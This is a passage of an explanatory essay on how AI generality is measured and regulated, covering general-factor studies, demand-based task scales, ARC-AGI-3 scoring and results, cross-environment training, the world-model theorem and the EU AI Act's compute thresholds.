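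The firm can use both kinds of scale. Its managers will guess that the office agent can do any job a clerk finds easy, and a curve based on how hard clerks find each job shows how often that guess will be wrong. To decide which scheduling jobs to give the agent, the firm would do better with a scale based on what makes those jobs hard for the agent.

### Whether one factor accounts for the scores

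In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, was responsible. If something similar is true of AI models, a good result in one domain is evidence of ability in the rest, and the firm could test an agent on fewer kinds of work.

Researchers look for such a factor in a table with one row per model and one column per test. They put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. Next they find the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. If it accounts for most of the variation in the table, a single number per model summarizes its scores well. Factor analysis, a related method, separates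 the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each.

If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five unrelated tests the share is 20%, and with five tests that correlate at 0.71 it is 77%.

Language models tend to have a stronger general factor than people. In Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), the factor accounts for 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 tests, compared with a typical 40% to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The two studies used different tests, so the higher figure is not evidence that the factor is getting stronger.

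An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest was comprehension, accounting for 33% of the shared variation. The *ADELE technical blog* treats this conflict as a sign that researchers don't yet know which tests would reveal the structure of AI abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and machines may need a different set.

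Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so models that rank highly in one field usually rank highly in others. On this basis, it combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index, which drew on 39 benchmarks, matches the individual scores very well. The next-largest pattern in the data is "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models.

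With a correlation of 0.68, one ranking explains less than half of the variation in the other, though some of the rest may be noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warn that such scores contain a lot of measurement error.

Comparing models from different years has the opposite effect and makes correlations look stronger. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate if the data cover enough years, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect with 19 models and five tests. The general factor accounted for 90% of the variation before he removed each test's upward trend over time and 77% afterward, so a strong factor remains, at least on those five tests.

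Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from early 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after that. But the last figure comes from four models, and he accepts that he can't confirm the change statistically.

He also subtracts the general factor and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. However, when five tests have nearly equal weights in a factor, as these do, subtracting it forces the remaining correlations to average roughly −0.25 regardless of the models. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with hard science questions, and school-level word problems correlate with writing code. That looks like a real division between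 difficult reasoning and routine execution, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Why a general factor is not a general ability

A company could sell three separate programs under one name, for law, mathematics and code, and improve all three before every release. Scores in the three subjects would then correlate almost perfectly across releases, and a factor analysis would find a very strong general factor. Yet the programs would have nothing in common, and deleting the mathematics program would not harm the other two.

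Real language models are not built like that, and their abilities may well rely on many of the same mechanisms, but the correlations can't establish this. Krakauer makes the same distinction between a statistical factor and a capacity that causes the scores, which psychologists have long debated about human intelligence tests. One alternative to Spearman's explanation is that each test draws on many small processes, and tests correlate because they share some of them. AI scores may also correlate because models train on much of the same text and their developers work to raise scores on the same benchmarks. An experiment would provide better evidence of a shared ability. For example, researchers could train a model further in one domain and check whether it improves in others.

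A general factor doesn't imply evenness either. Suppose three successive versions of the office agent score 75%, 85% and 95% on spreadsheets and 35%, 45% and 55% on scheduling. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but every version is 40 points worse at scheduling. The calculation removes this gap by first subtracting each test's average from its scores. All language models could therefore be uneven in the same way, and a general factor could still account for 100% of the variation in their scores.

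Also, the general factor describes a population of agents, but the firm is buying only one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a group with a very strong general factor can still include a few extreme specialists.

Finally, the tests may correlate because they are alike. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" partly because they thought their tests were too uniform, and that a true AGI should show its ability on spatial tests as well as verbal ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise treats the strong factor as a limitation of current evaluation, because so many benchmarks measure the same thing.

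A general factor is therefore good evidence of how a new language model will rank on tests like those in the table, but much weaker evidence of how well the model will perform in a domain unlike any those tests cover.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

A team that includes Hernández-Orallo has developed a method that predicts success from the demands of each task. The method, published in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), rates questions on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes to read and complete, which can also make it harder. Length matters because each added step is another chance to make a mistake.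 A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though each addition is no harder than before.

GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, a collection called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people who rated a sample of the questions. In an example from the 2025 version, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for the marble may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

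Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each of the 18 demands. At each level of a demand, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher, so that a failure was more likely to be due to that demand. A model's ability on a demand is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Each ability depends only on that model's own results, whereas a general factor can change when other models are added to the analysis.

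The profiles help explain why models seem to reason well on one test and badly on another. A small DeepSeek model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that typically rate 2 or less on those scales, but 13.3% on olympiad problems that rate 4 or 5. It got 59.1% on the science test GPQA, less than on an easier olympiad set. GPQA demands less reasoning than that set, but it also demands scientific knowledge, which the model lacked.

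Every benchmark in the collection either missed something its makers said it measured or measured something else as well. The questions on one civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning varied mainly in how much applied and social science they required. Such hidden demands could be another reason benchmarks with different names correlate.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each language model to predict whether the language model would answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They paired questions the language model got right with questions it got wrong and measured how often the statistical model gave the higher prediction to the one it got right, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

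| Questions predicted | Correct ordering | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 84% | 1 point |
| From new tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

Calibration error is the gap between the predicted and actual success rates. If an agent correctly answers 68% of the questions that had a predicted success rate of 70%, the error is 2 percentage points.

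The team compared this method with a language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions. On new tasks, the language model ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, only slightly fewer than the first method, but its calibration error was 7.5 points. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by Pablo Casares, a co-author of the paper, describes the gain in ordering as marginal and the gain in calibration as more striking. Calibration probably matters more to a firm, which needs to know whether an agent will succeed 70% or 95% of the time before deciding how much checking to do.

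These results are for text questions, and even the newest of the 15 models date from early 2025. The scales don't cover navigation, images or robotics, and Zhou and colleagues expect that grading agents' work may require better automated graders. In their preprint, they also report that predictions for new benchmarks got worse mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as most leading models now do. The collection has few very hard questions, so there is little data at the difficulty levels where strong models' success rates should fall. The team fitted the curves by adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and giving it half the total weight. Ability estimates above 5 depend heavily on that choice.

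The firm could still borrow the idea. Suppose it rates its own jobs and finds that the spreadsheet work requires quantitative reasoning at level 3 and almost no understanding of other people. The scheduling work requires little arithmetic but level 4 for working out what several colleagues want and know. If the agent's ability is 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4 in understanding other people, that would explain the scores of 95% on spreadsheets and 55% on scheduling. The firm could also expect the agent to have trouble with a job it has never been tested on, such as settling a dispute between two suppliers, and try it on a few dozen past disputes before giving it a current one.

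## Testing whether an agent can learn what it was not prepared for

Suppose a vendor builds simulations of 300 kinds of office work, from payroll to lease renewals, and trains its agent in all of them. The agent does well on any test that samples those 300, and it would be accurate to count each as a domain it can handle. But for each domain, the vendor's staff had to work out what the job involves and how to tell good work from bad, and they may have to do so again if a customer needs a 301st. Training on enough domains can therefore make an agent seem general when it isn't, which is the most serious objection to judging an agent by its breadth.

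ARC Prize argues similarly in *ARC-AGI-3* that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and can check their answers exactly, so their range grows wherever companies pay for the data and the checking. It claims that people's ability to reason, by contrast, doesn't depend on knowing the field. This overstates the difference, since most people reason badly about tax law until they have learned some, but a new clerk still needs far less preparation than 300 simulations.

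### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The standard version of the objection comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet points out that developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program, as the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or by supplying more training data. He imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but no number of examples would improve its ability to handle a situation unlike all of them.

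People treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have learned it and could presumably have learned other things. This inference fails for a machine that got its skill in another way. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had 45,000 years of practice and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

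Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it had encountered. If two trainees start with the same knowledge and get the same week of practice, the one who ends the week more skilled is more intelligent by this measure. The formal version expresses these quantities through the lengths of computer programs. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, so practical tests need proxies for them.

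He also grades systems by how new a situation they can handle.

| Grade | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by trying every continuation |
| Local ("robustness") | New cases of a known task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad ("flexibility") | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
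| Extreme ("generality") | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

A task can be new to a system without being new to its developers. If an engineer has read the manual for the stock-keeping program and written advice about it into the agent's prompt, the agent's first use of the program no longer fairly tests whether it can learn. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success at tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, which is what adaptation requires. He argues that even a test with many tasks measures only skill if the developers know the tasks in advance.

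Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when one only wants the task done. A firm whose twelve kinds of work never change has little reason to care how its agent became able to do them. In 2019 Chollet thought neural networks were close to the lookup program, but the ARC-AGI-3 paper from his organisation credits reasoning models with some real ability to adapt. The objection now is that one can't tell from a high score how much of it came from adaptation and how much from preparation.

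### A game without instructions

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test models on tasks that are new to both the models and their developers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner but isn't told that this is the goal.

The game first tests exploration, because the player has to try the keys to find out what they do. It also tests modelling, which means turning those observations into rules that predict what each key will do. The player must also set a goal, here by guessing that the pattern in the corner is a target. Planning and execution come last, when the player works out a sequence of turns and dips and corrects it if something unexpected happens.

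The designers tried to limit how much prior knowledge could help. The games rely only on assumptions that people seem to have from very early in life, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions like green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike.

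A language model still has far more knowledge than these early assumptions provide, and in 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than people should not take such a test. The extra knowledge has sometimes hurt performance. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook one game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves as a result.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that every game passed this test. Alberto claims in the newsletter commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

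The score compares moves. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of moves they used and takes roughly the middle one as the baseline, h. If the agent completes the level in a moves, then

level score = (h / a)²

If the human baseline is 20 moves and an agent needs 40, the agent scores (20/40)², or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which ARC Prize considers too generous for such an inefficient solution. ARC Prize also stops an agent that uses five times the baseline number of moves, when its score for the level would be only 4%. An agent that beats the baseline gets a little extra credit. The paper's text caps the score for a level at 115%, but its printed formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%.

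Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many moves as a person on each scores 25%. An agent that matches people on the first three levels but never solves the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%. The second agent scores higher even though it failed to learn the game, so evaluators should also report the share of levels completed.

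The benchmark counts only moves that affect the game, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them. This suits the aim of measuring how much experience an agent needs, but it makes the comparison with people less fair. ARC Prize asked its testers to stop after about 20 minutes on a game and paid a bonus for finishing, so for them trying a key was often quicker than thinking about it. On cost, Astra's 99.9% run came to $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

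### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The record with ARC Prize's common harness rose quickly after the launch.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The scores in the first row depend on the version of the scoring rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at launch with 0.37% and that Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. At the time, the baseline was the second-best of the ten people. ARC Prize later switched to the middle performer, an easier standard, and its April paper lists Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. That difference is trivial compared with the later gains. ARC Prize does not appear to have published a higher common-harness score since Astra's.

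ARC Prize studied 160 recorded attempts by the spring models GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The most common problem was that a model noticed what a key did but never built a rule from it. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 generated more theories, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any.

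Opus 4.7 also cleared the first level of one game in 37 moves while misunderstanding what a click did, because the level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. It still misunderstood the click in the second level and never recovered. Completing a task, at least an easy one, is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned how the task works.

Astra, by contrast, kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which changes to make in which order. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

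Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that AI systems might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people, so efficiency would still separate the two. It now reports that this holds for brute-force methods, but that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the benchmark's games are closed and predictable. It had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. This reasoning seems right, since the benchmark includes nothing like a supplier who changes his mind halfway through a negotiation, and he is harder to model than a coloured tile.

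### Training on lookalikes

An agent may need few moves in a new game because it learns quickly or because it has already played many similar games. ARC Prize distinguishes two ways a developer can overprepare an agent for its benchmark, by tuning it to the public games or by training it on large numbers of invented games in the same style. Private test games guard against tuning to the public games, but not fully against training on similar ones.

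*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the second might work. A model generates new puzzles in the style of the test, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeated millions of times, this could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt. ARC Prize believes something similar happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The benchmark uses those colours for those numbers, but ARC Prize's prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code.

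Similar doubts apply to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credits the model's ARC-AGI-3 result to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with two other models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common game mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

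Ning thinks the pattern is consistent with training on that genre of game, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. The benchmark is one person's work, and better reasoning may also explain part of the gain. Still, his comparison is the right kind of check. In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

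The objection to breadth would be much weaker if practice in one domain made agents better at unfamiliar ones. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They trained the model in one of four text environments and then measured its success in the other three. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (laboratory work).

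The model could do almost nothing in SciWorld at first, so the researchers gave one version preliminary training on examples from every environment except Sokoban. These are that version's success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
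| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training greatly improved the model in the environment where it practised but made it worse in every other environment. Across this model and another version without the preliminary training, success fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two increases, both in Sokoban, were 1.5 points or less.

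Similarity between environments didn't help much. SciWorld is harder than ALFWorld but has similar actions, yet training in ALFWorld hurt the model's performance in SciWorld more than training in Sokoban did. Liu and colleagues think the damage is smaller when an environment requires the agent to sift through a lot of information and make long plans, though they call this evidence indicative because they had only four environments.

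They tested the first of those ideas by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a remark that a wall is blue. For an agent trained in WebShop, this raised success in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, which is above its score before training. Step-by-step reasoning also helped. A model trained in ALFWorld without it succeeded at only 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% for one trained to reason first. The models without reasoning had probably learned shortcuts that worked only in the environment where they were trained.

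The experiment used a small model and one training environment at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when a large company trains a large model in thousands of environments. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that such variety produces general agents. They distinguish between more practice at the same tasks, new tasks under the same rules, and environments with different rules. New rules might change which actions are available, what they do, or what feedback the agent gets. When the rules keep changing, no fixed strategy works, so the agent has to learn how to find out the rules.

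This is the best reply to the objection about breadth, because it treats adaptation as something an agent could learn from enough breadth. People presumably learned part of their flexibility that way. But Chollet's objection can also apply to the collection of environments. If one generator produces all of them, an agent may learn the patterns they share and fail in an environment designed by someone else. The position paper's case for varied training is plausible. Testing a particular agent in environments from an unrelated source would show whether the training had worked for it.

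### What the world-model theorem establishes

A world model is whatever lets a system predict the effects of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proved that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have one. If the theorem applied to deployed agents, their success across many tasks would be evidence that they have a world model and not just a collection of skills.

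The theorem concerns an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The rules never change, though they may involve chance, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. For every goal that can be built from a certain number of steps, the agent must succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can observe its choices can then approximately reconstruct the environment's probabilities. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent gets better and its goals get longer.

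The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose the agent must submit an online form 100 times, and each submission succeeds with probability p. Before it starts, it chooses whether to aim for at most k successes or more than k. If p is 0.7, a good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It switches when k is close to 70, so its choices reveal p even if it has never stated a probability.

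A less than perfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. Suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best available, and it makes n submissions. In this simple case, the estimate of p is off by at most

√(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 5 percentage points for 100 submissions and 15 points for 10.

A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments the agent can only partly see. This makes the theorem more realistic, but it is still hard to apply to agents on the market. Nobody has shown that the office agent performs close to optimally on every long goal in its environment, and its 55% score on scheduling suggests that it doesn't. The software it uses also sometimes changes.

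The theorem is about competence in an environment the agent already handles, not how the agent came to have its model or how quickly it could build another. An agent trained for years on one firm's software could satisfy every assumption and still be unable to use the stock-keeping program. "Containing" a model is also a weak condition, since it means only that an observer could extract the information from the agent's choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one.

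*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a 2025 proof, apparently this one, as showing that general-purpose agents need world models. It then argues that the settings in which language agents work still lack a general-purpose world model. If both claims are right, today's agents are not general in the theorem's sense, even if they can do many jobs.

### Whether the learning lasts

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent carries what it learned on one level into the next. It doesn't test whether the agent would play better a week later, or whether learning one game helps it play another. Astra could therefore have earned its score even if it forgets everything once a game ends.

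A notes file can carry what the office agent learned into its next session, but the agent may fail to use the notes well, as GPT-5.5 did in the maze experiments. The vendor could instead train the model further on records of the firm's work, which would change the model itself.

An agent that learns the stock-keeping program through further training may get worse at something else, a drawback that Liu and colleagues measured. Their preliminary training protected the environments it included. After training in Sokoban, a model without the preliminary training fell from 34.4% to 15.0% success in WebShop, while the model with it fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. Success in Sokoban, which the preliminary training left out, became more vulnerable. After training in WebShop, the model with preliminary training fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in Sokoban, while the model without it barely changed. A vendor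 that trains the agent on its old jobs alongside the new one may limit the damage, but only for the jobs it includes.

Chollet's theory distinguishes between a learning system, which can learn from feedback, and the program it produces for a task, which is a fixed record of what the system had learned by a certain date. A deployed model that its vendor no longer trains is much like the program, with the vendor's research department as part of the learning system. The comparison isn't exact, because language models can pick up new rules within a conversation. Zhang and colleagues include memory as well as changes to the model in their account of learning, which seems right for judging a whole agent. An agent that uses its notes well enough to perform like a trained clerk every morning has learned the job in the sense that matters to the firm using it.

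There is little direct evidence about how well deployed agents learn things they were not prepared for over weeks or months. Until there is more, a high score on unfamiliar games is a poor reason to expect an agent to improve with experience.

### Running a novelty test

To test its office agent, the firm can commission about twenty small programs that nobody has used before. One might track stock by an invented system in which goods change category when they move between shelves. Someone unconnected with the vendor should write the programs, store them offline and make sure that the same trick doesn't work on several of them. As in ARC Prize's check, if one short solution works for two programs, the firm should replace one of them. It should also run random commands through each program to make sure that luck isn't enough to complete it.

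Next, the firm recruits ten people who have never seen the programs and records how many commands each needs. At least two should finish each program, or the task may be unclear. The agent then gets the same information as the people and one attempt per program. It may use general features such as its notes file. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet making a similar distinction between settings available to every customer and anything built with knowledge of the test.

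An agent can complete a program without learning its rules, just as Opus 4.7 cleared a level it had misunderstood. After each stage, the tester should ask the agent to predict the result of a command it hasn't tried, and then run the command. Correct predictions will usually distinguish an agent that has learned the rules from one that stumbled on a solution.

The firm should also check for leaks by searching the agent's logs for web queries about the test and its visible reasoning for facts that nobody gave it, like Gemini's colours. Because the programs pass through the vendor's servers during the test, the firm can't be sure that they are still secret afterwards and should write new ones for the next round. Practice versions can't replace these new programs. ARC Prize's (2026) announcement of a competition milestone mentions an entrant who found that results on the public games did not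 reliably predict results on the leaderboard.

Lookalike training is harder to detect because it can happen even when the test stays secret. The firm can write half of its programs in the style of ordinary business software and the other half with combinations of rules that no such software uses, then use human testers to check that the halves are equally difficult. It should also test the vendor's previous model. If the old model scores 40% on both halves, and the new one scores 80% on the ordinary half and 45% on the strange one, the vendor has probably trained the new model on programs like the ordinary ones. The firm should then treat 45% as the better estimate of how the agent will cope with something new.

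A week later, the firm should start a new session and give the agent the same programs with different data. It should run this test once with the agent's notes and once without them, to find out where any learning is stored. It should also change one rule to see whether the agent detects the change. If the vendor has trained the model further in the meantime, the firm should repeat some of the old spreadsheet and scheduling jobs to check whether the agent has become worse at them.

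## How laws, contracts and company policies draw the line

The firm's tests measured how many domains its office agent covers, how unevenly it performs and how well it learns unfamiliar programs, but few existing rules depend on the results. European law uses breadth to decide which AI models are subject to a particular set of duties, although it regulates finished agents mainly by their use. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract and later removed it. AI companies' own safety policies depend on whether a model has particular dangerous abilities, regardless of what else it can do.

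| Rule | Trigger | Breadth, AGI or neither |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Competence at a wide range of tasks | Breadth |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capabilities level with the most advanced models | Breadth, but mainly level of performance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose, such as screening job applicants | Neither |
| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, until April 2026 | A declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI | AGI |
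| Safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A particular dangerous capability | Neither |

### What counts as general in EU law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products (European Commission, *Article 3*). A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. In the office agent, the neural network is the model, and the network together with its harness is the system.

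The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth at some level of performance, but gives no numbers for "wide" or "competently". The definition doesn't include evenness or adaptation. Adaptation appears only in the definition of an AI system, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", an agent counts as an AI system whether it masters the stock-keeping program in a week or never does. The Act has no separate category for AGI, so a model that met every definition of AGI would still be classed as a general-purpose AI model, like the one behind an ordinary chatbot.

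*Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, on the blog joiningdots, compares the Act's idea of generality to what economists call a general-purpose technology, such as electricity. The blog is right that the Act doesn't need the concept of AGI, but the comparison is loose. Electricity counts as a general-purpose technology because it spread through so many industries, whereas a model qualifies under the Act because of what it can do, even if hardly anyone uses it.

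The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Capabilities count as this advanced if they match or exceed those of the leading models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it, where each operation is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

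The Commission can also designate a model below that line as having systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, whether it can learn new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. This is the clearest case of EU law considering adaptation as well as breadth. But no single item on the list is decisive, and a model that learned slowly could still present a systemic risk for other reasons.

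### Training compute as a stand-in for generality

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it will recognise "significant generality". According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these types of output because they are flexible enough for many different tasks.

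The compute of a training run depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. For language models, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's AI Office wanted to combine size and data into one number. The reasoning seems to be that a bigger network trained on more text usually picks up more skills.

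The Commission raised the line tenfold from the 10^22 in its draft (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025), but it is still low by current standards. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes eight reference models in the guidelines whose compute ranges from just below the line to several times above it. These models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

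At the other extreme, Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the calculations). If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate, the cluster would pass 10^23 FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10^25 in about three days. Crossing either threshold is therefore very little evidence that a model is close to AGI.

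A model can also exceed the guidelines' compute threshold and still not count as general-purpose. PYMNTS describes examples from the guidelines in which each model took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold. A model trained on a broad range of internet text counts as general-purpose, but models trained only to transcribe speech or only to turn text into speech do not. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds models specialised in sharpening images, forecasting the weather or playing games to the excluded examples. A program like AlphaGo would therefore fall outside the category however much compute its training used.

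A model below the line can also qualify, as an exception, if it is general enough. Hard cases therefore depend on the meaning of "significant generality". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that this phrase remains undefined. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

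### Whether compute is a good measure

Training compute measures how much computation a developer used to train a model, but the model's breadth depends on what the training consisted of. The two speech models are one example. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the extra compute usually made the model worse outside the environment where it was trained.

Training compute also leaves out everything that happens after training. For example, changing the harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing its training compute. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, such as training a small model on a larger one's answers. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models unless somebody lowers it. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology makes this necessary, but *General-purpose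 AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* still lists future-proofing and enforceability among the open questions about the law.

The main argument for using compute is that it is easy to check. A developer can calculate it from its own records, and an inspector could compare the result with the number of chips and the length of the training run. The figure is also available early. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, when there may be no finished model to test.

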